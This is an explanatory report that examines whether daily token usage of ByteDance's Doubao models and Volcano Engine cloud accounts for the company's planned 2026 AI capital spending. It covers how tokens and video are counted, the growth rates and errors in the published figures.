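# Doubao and Volcano Engine usage as the demand behind ByteDance's 2026 AI spending

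## ByteDance's 2026 budget and the usage said to explain it

ByteDance, the privately held Chinese internet company that owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, is one of China's largest buyers of computing equipment for artificial intelligence. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for 2026. Press accounts of the plan also described heavy use of ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, implying that the company had to buy more chips to meet demand for its AI. That explanation is plausible, but the accounts don't show in detail how the usage would lead to the planned spending. The budget figures come from unnamed people, and most of the usage figures come from ByteDance.

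### The app, the models and the cloud

Press reports often confuse the Doubao app with the Doubao models. The app is a consumer chatbot that ByteDance launched in August 2023. Like ChatGPT, it answers questions, runs searches and makes images and video. Fortune put it at 157 million monthly users and called it China's most-used AI app. The app runs on the Doubao models, a family of large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), along with related models for speech, images and video.

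The app runs on these models, and so do other parts of ByteDance. Within months of the models' release in May 2024, more than 50 businesses inside the company were using them heavily, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark).

Volcano Engine, also called Volcengine, is ByteDance's cloud company. It sells other businesses access to the Doubao models (model-as-a-service). GeekPark described a company rule that ByteDance's own apps and its outside customers use the same product, on the same platform and technical design. The launch of the Doubao 2.1 models in June 2026 followed that pattern. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that Volcano Engine opened them to outside developers while ByteDance was adding them to the Doubao app, its programming tool TRAE and Coze, its platform for building AI agents.

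So a usage figure for "Doubao" may cover just the chatbot or everything that runs on the models, which is a far larger total. The published token figures cover the models.

### Tokens, and what the money buys

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be short words or fragments of longer ones. Providers count the tokens that go in (the question, plus any documents or earlier conversation sent with it) and the tokens that come out. For video, a token is a computed billing unit.

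Businesses also buy model access by the token. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), an article in China's Securities Times (证券时报).

ByteDance's 2026 budget covers both training and inference, but daily token figures measure only inference. Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Every token of inference takes some computing, so the load rises with use. Training is not directly tied to use, since a company could spend heavily on training a model that nobody ever opened.

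Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips, servers and buildings. Rent is usually an operating expense. Buying a chip therefore adds to a company's capital expenditure, while renting the same chip in someone else's data centre typically does not, even if it does the same work.

### The Financial Times report

*ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, 2025) is one of the fuller summaries of the Financial Times account, which was published on 22 or 23 December 2025, depending on the time zone. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2026, compared with about 150 billion yuan spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. About half would go on advanced semiconductors, and the two people put spending on AI processors at 85 billion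 yuan. That leaves some 75 billion yuan, presumably for everything else a data centre needs, including memory, networking, power supply, cooling and buildings.

The report also covered a possible purchase of Nvidia's H200, a chip a step below the company's best, which the US government had just said it would let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. ByteDance intended to buy 20,000 of them as a test order at about $20,000 each. Invezz's *TikTok owner plans $23B investment in AI capex* (2025) attributes the planned order to a single person. The order would come to $400 million, or roughly 3% of the 85 billion yuan processor budget. But if ByteDance could buy H200s freely, its capital expenditure for 2026 could rise significantly.

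The 160 billion yuan excludes foreign leases, which companies typically book as operating expenses, so it understates ByteDance's total spending on AI computing. ByteDance was spending billions of dollars renting data centres abroad, where it could legally use Nvidia's most advanced chips. It used this capacity to train models and to serve customers outside China, Zhang and Xing write. The omission therefore matters more for the cost of training Doubao's models than for the cost of serving its users in China.

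ByteDance did not respond to the Financial Times's request for comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its brief item in Business Recorder, *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025). Some support came later from *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), which cited two people who described a preliminary plan, discussed late in 2025, for 160 billion yuan of AI capital expenditure. They may be the same two people the Financial Times cited, but they spoke to a different newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

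The December figure was also only a plan, and ByteDance's plans change. In May 2026 Feng reported that the budget had passed 200 billion yuan, and later that month Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing more than twice that. For 2025, the Financial Times first reported a plan to spend $12 billion on AI infrastructure, which Asia Financial repeated that January, but the Financial Times later gave a figure of 150 billion yuan, or about $21 billion. Either the plan grew a great deal during 2025 or the two figures cover different things. In both cases, a December figure for the following year is best treated as a rough starting point.

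### A hundred billion yuan for Nvidia

On 31 December 2025 the South China Morning Post published a second figure, again from unnamed people familiar with the matter. ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's AI chips in 2026, up from roughly 85 billion yuan in 2025, if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Rajan (2025) reported this for Reuters the same day, converting the sum to $14.29 billion, but said Reuters could not immediately verify it. The budget was subject to change, according to The American Bazaar's longer summary.

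The Financial Times also reports a figure of 85 billion, but for something different.

| | Financial Times, 22–23 December 2025 | South China Morning Post, 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What 85 billion yuan refers to | AI processors, planned for 2026 | Nvidia chips, bought in 2025 |
| Figure for 2026 | 85 billion yuan | About 100 billion yuan |
| Chips covered by the 2026 figure | AI processors, no maker specified | Nvidia only |
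| Condition | Access to Nvidia chips uncertain | H200 sales allowed in China |

The two figures for 2026 are reasonably consistent if read as one budget under two scenarios. The Financial Times's sources said that ByteDance would spend more if it could buy H200s without restriction, and the South China Morning Post's figure of 100 billion yuan is for that scenario. The gap between the scenarios is probably wider than the apparent 15 billion yuan, because the larger figure excludes whatever ByteDance spends on Chinese chips.

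If ByteDance really spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips alone in 2025, then a 2026 budget of 85 billion yuan for all AI processors would be at best no increase, in a year when the company was supposedly stepping up its spending. This is possible, because a company with a stockpile can buy less the following year. Liu, in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, cites three people with direct knowledge who said that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, and describes it hoarding them for fear that Washington would cut off supply. It is also possible that a source or reporter attached the same number to the wrong year. The published accounts do not settle the question, so it is sensible to take 85 to 100 billion yuan as the range ByteDance expected, at the turn of the year, to spend on processors in 2026.

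The condition attached to the upper figure was large. At $20,000 a chip, 100 billion yuan would buy about 715,000 H200s, about 35 times the test order. Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock at the time, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI Daily* (de Sa-Mota, 2025). In May 2026, Feng wrote, Beijing had still not cleared Chinese companies to import H200s. By December, ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

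### The usage figures set beside the budget

The Financial Times report cited Goldman Sachs analysts as saying that ByteDance handled more than 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, against 43 trillion for Google. On 16 October, Volcano Engine announced that daily use of the Doubao models had passed 30 trillion tokens as of the end of September, according to the newsletter datayuan (2025), in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) attributes the number to Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, and gives 12.7 trillion for March. Goldman's October figure for ByteDance is therefore most likely the company's own September figure. Zhang and Xing describe it as a measure of consumer use, which is too narrow because it also includes calls from business customers.

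The American Bazaar's summary of the South China Morning Post report gives a later figure of more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, up from 4 trillion a year earlier, and attributes these tokens to "ByteDance's chatbot Doubao". But Tan had announced the figure on 18 December for the Doubao model, as Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Releases Doubao Large Model 1.8* (2025) shows, and said in the same speech that more than 100 business customers had each used over a trillion tokens in total. Treating the 50 trillion as chatbot traffic would greatly overestimate how much people used the chatbot.

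These numbers count tokens, and reading them as requests would be a worse mistake, since 50 trillion requests a day would be more than 300,000 for each of the app's 157 million monthly users. One request can use thousands of tokens, particularly if it includes a long document or the model reasons at length before it answers. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per request, 50 trillion tokens would be 25 billion requests, from people and software together. The same questions could also produce far more or far fewer tokens depending on the model's settings. Volcano Engine's October announcement included a new setting that shortened the model's reasoning and cut its output tokens by 77.5%, with no loss of quality by the company's account.

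None of this shows that usage drove the budget. In the summaries of the Financial Times report, no source says that ByteDance arrived at 160 billion yuan by forecasting token use. The summaries present the plan mainly as an effort to catch up with American rivals. City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* (2025) reports that the chips are for training and running models across ByteDance's apps, advertising tools and cloud services, which include much more than Doubao. The American Bazaar comes closest to a causal claim when it says that ByteDance's computing needs had risen across its apps, cloud business and language models.

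The growth rates do not match in any simple way either. Daily tokens rose more than tenfold in the year to December 2025, while the planned budget for 2026 was about 7% above 2025 spending. Usage may still explain the budget, because a budget pays for chips that add to those already running, and engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens out of each chip. But the fact that both figures are large and rising is little evidence of a link.

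### How to check the link

A reader can test the explanation by tracing the computing from the user to the invoice. Each step depends on the one before it, so an early error affects every later step.

1. Establish what the daily token figure counts: whose traffic it includes, and whether a token of video or of re-read text costs as much computing as a token of fresh writing.
2. Measure the growth. Chips that ByteDance bought in earlier years can carry much of the earlier load, so the purchases of 2026 should be set against the tokens that 2026 added. ByteDance drew up the plan in late 2025 and could only have worked from a forecast of these.
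3. Divide the traffic between the Doubao app, ByteDance's other products and outside businesses. This also bears on who pays, since Volcano Engine's customers are charged by the token.
4. Convert tokens into chips. Multiply the tokens per day by the arithmetic that each one requires, then divide by the arithmetic that one chip completes in a day at a realistic rate of use. The number of chips times the price of each gives a sum in yuan.
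5. Compare that sum with what ByteDance bought and rented, including the foreign leases that the 160 billion yuan leaves out.
6. Assign the remainder to other causes, such as training, advertising systems, stockpiling or dearer components. If inference on the Doubao models accounts for most of the 85 to 100 billion yuan of processors, the usual explanation holds up. If it accounts for a tenth, most of the chip budget needs a different one.

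## Working out what the daily token figure counts

In June 2026 Volcano Engine's Tan Dai said average daily token use of the Doubao models was more than 180 trillion. 证券时报 credited the growth to AI programming, AI video and AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Volcano Engine has not published a breakdown of the total, which matters for the chip estimate because tokens of newly written text, re-read text and video take different amounts of computing to process.

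### Whose traffic the total includes

ByteDance's own products and its outside customers use the Doubao models through the same platform, so the daily token total should include both. The Doubao app is only one part of it. In December 2025, when the total was just over 50 trillion tokens, the app had more than 100 million daily users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025).

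Some accounts describe a narrower count. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, presented the April figure as a sign of "explosive enterprise demand". CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, described the tokens as "cloud-based" calls at Volcano Engine, mostly from within China. Taken literally, that description could also include tokens from other companies' models hosted on Volcano Engine.

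Outside customers probably accounted for less than half of Doubao's daily tokens in 2025. IDC, a market research firm, estimates that Volcano Engine's public-cloud use averaged only about 2.6 trillion tokens a day that year, while the Doubao total rose from about 4 trillion to more than 50 trillion. Most of the Doubao total must be traffic that IDC didn't count, most likely from ByteDance's own products.

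Ordinary chat is not enough to fill the gap either. iFeng Tech's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) gives the app more than 200 million daily users, which would be up to 900,000 tokens each if the app accounted for all 180 trillion daily tokens. Google's developer guide *了解和统计 token 数量* gives a rule of thumb of about 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens, so a 300-word answer is about 375 to 500 tokens. At that rate, 900,000 tokens would be at least 1,800 such answers per user per day.

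Volcano Engine has not disclosed how the total divides among the Doubao app, other ByteDance products and outside customers, or how much comes from abroad. It has not said whether the total includes ByteDance's internal testing or text that the models generate for training other models. The averaging period is also unclear, because "average daily" could refer to a month or to a single week of high usage.

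### Text that the model reads more than once

A chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message, which partly explains the 900,000-token figure. A conversation with 20 questions of 100 tokens each and 20 answers of 400 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens of text. Reprocessing the earlier exchanges at every turn adds 95,000 tokens of input, so the provider counts 105,000. At that rate, 900,000 tokens is between eight and nine such conversations a day, which is still too many for an average user but far less implausible than 1,800 answers.

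Agents inflate the count in the same way, but by more, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times on one task and send the history with each call.

Providers avoid repeating most of this work by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already read. The re-sent text is then called "cached input", and it takes much less computing than fresh input, so Volcano Engine charges less for it. Cached input for Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens, a fifth of the price of fresh input, according to 证券时报.

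Together with the 6 yuan for fresh input and 30 yuan for output, that price makes it possible to estimate how much of the traffic is cached. Zhang, in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*, reports an overall cost of 1.96 yuan per million tokens for programming and agent work. Let *c*, *f* and *w* be the shares of cached input, fresh input and written output. If the average uses list prices, then

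1.2*c* + 6*f* + 30*w* = 1.96, where *c* + *f* + *w* = 1.

The cached input share, *c*, would be 84% if there were no output and 97% if there were no fresh input. In a realistic case where output is 1% of tokens, cached input is about 89% and fresh input about 10%. So in this kind of work, at least five of every six tokens counted are cached input that the model has already processed.

That is high but not extreme. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. For one small OpenAI model in November 2026, it estimated that 96% of tokens were input and that about 78% of the input came from the cache. Cached input therefore made up about three-quarters of the model's tokens.

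Volcano Engine has not stated that the 180 trillion includes cached input, but it very likely does, because the 1.96 yuan average makes sense only if the company counts cached tokens. Google's developer tools also include cached input in a request's reported usage, along with the "thinking" tokens a model generates before it answers. Thinking tokens were probably a small part of the Doubao total in 2025. Datayuan reports that business users turned on the models' deep-thinking mode only 18% of the time because it was slower and more expensive.

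### How seconds of video become tokens

ByteDance's video-generation model, Seedance, doesn't produce words, so Volcano Engine calculates a number of tokens from the size and length of the clip:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

Width and height are in pixels. A reseller's page, *doubao-seedance-1-0-pro-250528* (2025), gives this formula and cites Volcano Engine's price document. Because 1,024 is 32 × 32, the formula amounts to one token for each 32-by-32-pixel block in each frame.

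Volcano Engine's own worked example fits the formula. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026) cites a figure from the company's website of about 308,880 tokens for a 15-second clip, or 20,592 a second. At 24 frames a second, the formula gives exactly 20,592 tokens a second for a picture of 1,248 by 704 pixels, which is slightly smaller than standard 720p.

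For one second at standard sizes and 24 frames a second, the formula gives:

- 720p: 1,280 × 720 × 24 ÷ 1,024 = 21,600 tokens
- 1080p: 1,920 × 1,080 × 24 ÷ 1,024 = 48,600 tokens
- 4K: 3,840 × 2,160 × 24 ÷ 1,024 = 194,400 tokens

*How Video Token Pricing Actually Works*, from Segmind, another Seedance reseller, also lists 21,600 tokens per second for 720p video. One second of 720p video therefore adds as many tokens to a total as roughly 50 written answers of 300 words each, and a five-second clip adds as many as roughly 250.

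*Seedance 2.5 has a minimum billing window* explains that when a customer supplies a video to edit, Volcano Engine's formula adds the seconds of input to the seconds of output. Turning a ten-second clip into a new five-second one counts as 15 seconds. A total of video tokens is therefore not an exact measure of how much finished video people made.

The price of a video token also varies with resolution. *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*, from Segmind, lists a million tokens at $7.37 for 720p and $4.21 for 4K when the customer supplies only text or an image. A second of 4K video has nine times as many tokens as a second of 720p but costs about five times as much. If prices follow computing costs even loosely, the same number of video tokens can require quite different amounts of computing.

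### How much of the total could be video

Suppose that 150 million people each made 30 seconds of video a day. At a round 40,000 tokens per second of video, those 4.5 billion seconds would come to 180 trillion tokens, which is the entire June 2026 figure. The total would be 97 trillion at 720p and about 219 trillion at 1080p.

This example is not realistic, since it would require about three-quarters of the app's daily users to make video every day and would leave no tokens for text. But it does show how little video it takes to move the total. If just 1% of those users made video, they would add 1.8 trillion tokens, equal to 3.6 billion text answers of 500 tokens each.

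Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, names AI-generated video as the main driver of the Doubao total and writes that a single video can use tens of millions of tokens. By the formula, a single clip uses fewer. Ten million tokens would make nearly eight minutes of 720p video, but Seedance 2.0 makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds, and even a 15-second clip in 4K uses about 2.9 million. Yang's figure could be right for a finished film that took dozens of clips and discarded attempts to make.

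Prices put a tighter limit on how much of the total can be video that customers pay for. At Volcano Engine's list price of 46 yuan per million tokens for video made without a source clip, June's 180 trillion daily tokens would cost 8.3 billion yuan a day, which would exceed ByteDance's planned 160 billion yuan of capital spending in under three weeks. CnTechPost reports that the company originally targeted just over 10 billion yuan of 2026 revenue from model access and later raised that target. If all of the original target came from video at the list price, customers would be buying only about 0.6 trillion tokens a day. A target ten times larger would cover 6 trillion, or 3% of the June total.

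So if video makes up a large part of the 180 trillion tokens, ByteDance must be giving most of it away in its own apps or selling it at steep discounts. That is possible, because the Doubao app offers video generation, but there is no published evidence of how much video its users generate. Text that agents re-read as they work could also produce a total this large without much video.

### Google's and OpenAI's figures

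Goldman Sachs's October 2025 figure for Google, 43 trillion tokens a day, comes from Google's Q3 earnings call, where the company announced over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month "across all our surfaces". It is reasonably comparable to the Doubao total, since both appear to count tokens from the company's own products and from outside developers.

By May 2026 Google's total had reached 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 105 trillion a day, less than the 120 trillion that Volcano Engine had announced for Doubao in early April. ByteDance's apparent lead could depend entirely on how, or whether, Google counts generated video, which Google doesn't explain in its announcements. The gap of 15 trillion tokens is equal to about 46 million 15-second clips at 720p.

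Google's newer figures cover only its API, the channel through which other companies' software calls its models. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put this traffic at about 22 billion tokens a minute, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion a minute in October, or about 46 trillion a day. That is more than four times the API traffic of October 2025, which was 7 billion a minute, or 10 trillion a day. The 43 trillion a day of a year earlier is not comparable because it included Search and everything else.

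OpenAI's figures have the same limit. OpenAI (2025) announced 6 billion tokens a minute "on the API platform", or about 8.6 trillion a day, which leaves out ChatGPT. Panto's compilation of OpenAI statistics for 2026 gives 15 billion a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day. Comparing these figures with the Doubao total would give the almost certainly false impression that ByteDance runs many times more AI than OpenAI. According to CnTechPost's summary, LatePost listed OpenAI, Google and ByteDance as the only companies above 100 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. That would put nearly four-fifths of OpenAI's tokens outside the API, which is believable because Google's share outside the API was a little over three-quarters in October 2025.

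### China's national total

The National Data Administration, the Chinese government agency for data policy, publishes a national count of tokens used. On 24 March 2026, its director, Liu Liehong, told reporters that China had averaged more than 140 trillion tokens a day so far that month, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 (Zhu, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). Nine days later, Volcano Engine announced 120 trillion a day for Doubao alone.

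Yang accepts both numbers as stated and concludes that one company accounts for most of China's AI use. That would leave about 20 trillion tokens a day for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and every business that runs a model on its own machines. The earlier figures give reason to doubt this conclusion. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) gives the official number for mid-2025, and an article on the Fujian provincial government's website (2026) gives the one for the start of 2025.

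| Tokens per day | National total | Doubao models | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2024–25 | Just over 1 trillion | 4 trillion | Less than zero |
| Mid-2025 | Over 30 trillion | About 16 trillion (end of May) | About 14 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | Over 50 trillion | Up to 50 trillion |
| March to early April 2026 | Over 140 trillion | Over 120 trillion | About 20 trillion |

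ByteDance's count for the start of 2025 is four times the count for all of China, so the two must have covered different things, unless one of them was wrong. The last two rows are also odd, because they imply that everyone else's use fell by more than half in three months during a boom.

Timing explains some of the later discrepancy. The official figure is an average for the first weeks of March, while Volcano Engine's is from 2 April. LatePost reported on 25 March that ByteDance had passed 100 trillion tokens a day after growing by over 60% in less than two months. At that pace, growing from 100 to 120 trillion would take about three weeks. Doubao may therefore have averaged around 100 trillion in early March, which would leave about 40 trillion of the official figure for everyone else. The two figures are compatible if use outside ByteDance was flat or slightly down since December.

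If that seems unlikely, the official count must leave out something that Volcano Engine includes. This may be calls from outside China, ByteDance's use of its own models, or generated video. Huanqiu's *词元消耗量成AI产业发展“晴雨表” 新型商业逻辑正加速演进* explains the official figure by listing the words that users type, the text that models write and the images they recognise, but it doesn't mention generating video. The state broadcaster's account of the press conference, *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿* (Chen, 2026), reports what Liu Liehong said but doesn't explain how the tokens were counted.

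Even people close to the official count use it imprecisely. Huanqiu quotes an adviser to the agency who equates 140 trillion tokens with 1,000 trillion Chinese words, or about seven words per token. But the same article defines a token as about one character, word or symbol.

The national figure is therefore a poor denominator for Doubao's share of Chinese AI use, and it is also out of date. In TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), a senior official at a government research institute was still citing the March number in July, when Doubao's own total was already 180 trillion.

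### What to ask before using a token figure

A daily token figure may cover one app, an API or everything a company runs, and press reports often omit which one. The date and averaging period also matter a lot, because use can grow by 60% in two months.

The daily figure also depends on what the provider counts as a token. For text, the main uncertainty is how much of the total is cached input. For video, it is whether the total uses the billing formula and at what resolution people make their clips. Companies rarely disclose these details, so calculating with a range is safer than picking one value.

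The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and reveal little about real use. Computing effort is the right thing to measure when checking a chip budget, but tokens measure it badly. Suppose that 5% of the 180 trillion daily tokens are video and 90% of the rest are cached input. Only about 17 trillion tokens a day would then be fresh input or newly written text. An estimate that assumed every token took as much computing as uncached text would be far too high for the cached part, and could be too high or too low for the video.

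## Measuring how fast usage grew

A token count that overstates computing use can still measure growth if the company counts the same way each time. Volcano Engine has announced the Doubao models' average daily token usage every few months since May 2024, usually at its own conferences.

### The published figures

The first figure dates from 15 May 2024, when Tan Dai told a Volcano Engine conference that the Doubao models processed 120 billion tokens of text a day and generated 30 million images, according to Huanqiu's *字节跳动豆包大模型日均处理能力显著,文本与图片生成量庞大* (2024). The Chongqing Evening News (2024) reported that daily use had passed 500 billion tokens by late July.

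Three of the later figures need some checking. The 4 trillion for December 2024 comes from The American Bazaar's summary and is consistent with Pandaily's report that the 50 trillion of December 2025 was more than ten times the level of a year earlier. The usual figure for the end of May 2025 is 16.4 trillion, which is consistent with datayuan's report that usage grew by over 80% between then and the end of September, when the total passed 30 trillion.

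The third figure is 63 trillion tokens a day, for the turn of 2025–26. It appears in EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*, dated 29 December 2025, 11 days after Tan announced "over 50 trillion". Volcano Engine's next announcement, in early April 2026, supports the higher figure. The company said that use had doubled in three months to more than 120 trillion, which is 1.9 times 63 trillion but 2.4 times 50 trillion. An unsigned web page, OpenClaw Eco's *ByteDance's Doubao LLM Daily Token Usage Soars to 120 Trillion*, also gives 63 trillion as the starting point, though its writer may have copied the number.

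| When | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2024 | 120 billion | Huanqiu |
| Late July 2024 | Over 500 billion | Chongqing Evening News |
| December 2024 | 4 trillion | The American Bazaar |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | KrASIA, Fortune |
| End of May 2025 | 16.4 trillion | Consistent with datayuan |
| End of September 2025 | Over 30 trillion | datayuan |
| Mid-December 2025 | Over 50 trillion | Pandaily |
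| Late December 2025 | 63 trillion | EqualOcean |
| 25 March 2026 (date of report) | Over 100 trillion | CnTechPost, citing LatePost |
| End of March 2026 | Over 120 trillion | Cheng |
| June 2026 | Over 180 trillion | 证券时报 |

Volcano Engine does not appear to have published a newer total between June and early December 2026. It held its 2025 winter conference on 18 December, so the next figure may come at about the same time this year.

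### Computing the growth rate

The simplest measure is the ratio of two figures. Going from 4 trillion to 50 trillion tokens a day in the twelve months to December 2025 is 12.5-fold growth. Ratios over different lengths of time are hard to compare, though, so it helps to convert them into a doubling time:

doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 2025, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 2.53, or about 3.3 months, which means growth of 23% a month. From the end of March to June 2026, the total rose by a factor of 1.5, from 120 to 180 trillion. The doubling time for that period is 3 × 0.693 ÷ 0.405, or about 5.1 months, which means growth of 14% a month.

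The next table applies the formula to each period, using 63 trillion as the figure for the end of 2025. The last column shows the increase divided by the number of months.

| Period | Growth | Doubling time | Daily tokens added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2024 | 33-fold | 1.4 months | 0.6 trillion |
| December 2024–March 2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.8 months | 2.9 trillion |
| March–May 2025 | 1.3-fold | 5.4 months | 1.9 trillion |
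| May–September 2025 | 1.8-fold | 4.6 months | 3.4 trillion |
| September–December 2025 | 2.1-fold | 2.8 months | 11 trillion |
| December 2025–March 2026 | 1.9-fold | 3.2 months | 19 trillion |
| March–June 2026 | 1.5-fold | 5.1 months | 20 trillion |

IDC's public-cloud estimates offer a partial outside check on the company's claim of more than tenfold growth in 2025. Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026) gives IDC's total for 2024 as 114.2 trillion tokens, of which Volcano Engine had 46.4%, or about 53 trillion. For 2025, 证券时报 gives 1,944 trillion and a share of 49.5%, or about 962 trillion. Volcano Engine's public-cloud traffic therefore grew about 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. That growth in annual totals isn't directly comparable with a December-to-December ratio, but it makes the company's claim easier to believe.

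### Whether growth slowed in 2026

When Tan announced the 180 trillion figure in June 2026, he said that growth showed no sign of slowing. Measured by quarterly percentages, he was wrong, because growth fell from 90% in the first quarter to 50% in the second. Most other reasonable ways of measuring growth fit his claim better.

In absolute terms, growth held steady, with daily use rising by 19 trillion tokens a month and then by 20 trillion. The annual comparison also supports Tan. The March 2026 figure was 9.4 times that of March 2025, and the June figure was 11 times that of the end of May 2025. Measured from the 50 trillion that Tan announced in December, use rose 3.6-fold in the following six months, doubling every 3.2 months, almost exactly the pace of 2025. Measured from 63 trillion instead, it doubled about every four months, a mild slowdown.

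One slow quarter is also thin evidence, since growth was just as slow between March and May 2025 and then picked up again.

The national count does not settle whether demand was weakening. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion tokens a day across China as of June, against 140 trillion in March. At face value, national use rose 3.6-fold while Doubao's rose 1.5-fold, and use outside ByteDance rose from perhaps 20–40 trillion tokens a day to about 320 trillion. It seems more likely that the June count covered more than the March count than that use grew this much. The national figures were already hard to reconcile with Doubao's, so they are weak evidence of whether ByteDance was losing ground.

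The absolute increase in usage matters more for the chip budget than the percentage increase. Daily use rose by about 117 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026, roughly twice the increase of about 59 trillion in all of 2025, even though percentage growth slowed.

A simple forecast made when ByteDance was drawing up its 2026 budget, starting from 50 trillion and assuming another year of growth like 2025, would have given 177 trillion by June 2026 and 625 trillion by December. The June forecast would have been nearly right. The December forecast looks much less reliable, since adding 20 trillion a month from June gives only 300 trillion, and doubling every 5.1 months gives about 405 trillion. With forecasts this far apart, a chip budget could depend heavily on the growth rate planners chose, though there is no evidence that ByteDance used this method.

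### What happened alongside the growth in 2025

The main releases of 2025 line up with the token figures as follows:

- **January:** ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro. Daily use more than tripled between December and March, the fastest growth of the year.
- **June:** Doubao 1.6 and the video model Seedance 1.0 Pro came out. Use rose by about 83% between the end of May and the end of September.
- **16 October:** Volcano Engine added adjustable reasoning lengths to Doubao 1.6 and launched a lighter version, along with new speech models. Use roughly doubled between the end of September and the end of December.
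- **18 December:** Doubao 1.8 and Seedance 1.5 Pro arrived.

Attributing the growth in 2025 to particular releases is mostly guesswork. KrASIA, datayuan and Pandaily report the totals without crediting any particular product. TechNode's December report on the Doubao app comes closest to documenting a link. It connects the app's user growth to its image and video features and to traffic from Douyin and the news app Toutiao, but it doesn't show how many tokens those users added.

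Volcano Engine tends to announce a token total and a new model at the same event, so press reports put them side by side even though the model came too late to have contributed to the total. Doubao 1.8 can't explain the 50 trillion tokens announced at its launch, and businesses couldn't call Seedance 1.5 Pro from their own software until 23 December.

In April, Tan attributed the rapid growth in early 2026 to "a boom in AI-powered video generation and the faster adoption of AI agents", Cheng reported. Tan sells both and gave no breakdown. LatePost's March report of 60% growth to 100 trillion implies about 62 trillion in late January, which is no higher than the December figure. Either use was flat in January and nearly doubled in the next two months, or LatePost was measuring from the December figure and got the interval slightly wrong. If use was flat in January, the surge began at about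 the time ByteDance started testing Seedance 2.0, in February, which would be consistent with Tan's point about video.

But outside customers of Seedance 2.0 can't have contributed much to that surge. Wallstreetcn reports that until April a customer had to commit at least 10 million yuan to use the model. At the list price of 46 yuan per million tokens, that sum buys about 0.22 trillion tokens, less than 0.2% of one day's use at the end of March. If new video tools drove the growth, most of the traffic probably came through ByteDance's own apps or from its older video models.

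### Errors in reported figures

Most of the published figures are thresholds, such as "over" 50, 120 or 180 trillion. Actual use can be well above the threshold, as the figure of 63 trillion reported days after "over 50 trillion" suggests. Reporters also leave out the "over". iFeng Tech wrote that use had "reached" 180 trillion, while 证券时报 reported that it had passed that level. Small differences in the totals can change the growth rate considerably. If the true figures for March and June 2026 were each up to 10 trillion above the threshold, the doubling time for that quarter could be anywhere from 4.5 to 6.4 months.

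The dates are also imprecise. Cheng's report of 120 trillion appeared on 2 April, but TechNode gives the figure as of March, and a Volcano Engine vice president quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026) dated it to the end of that month. Dating it to April would give a faster growth rate to June.

Translation causes much bigger errors. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so 1200亿 is 120 billion and 120万亿 is 120 trillion. Reading 亿 as "billion" makes a number ten times too large. GMT8 Press' *The daily average consumption of Doubao Token has increased 1000 times* (2026) gave the March total as 1.2 trillion, a hundredth of the actual 120 trillion. The mistake can be caught from the article's own figures, because it also reports thousandfold growth from 120 billion, and 1.2 trillion would be only tenfold.

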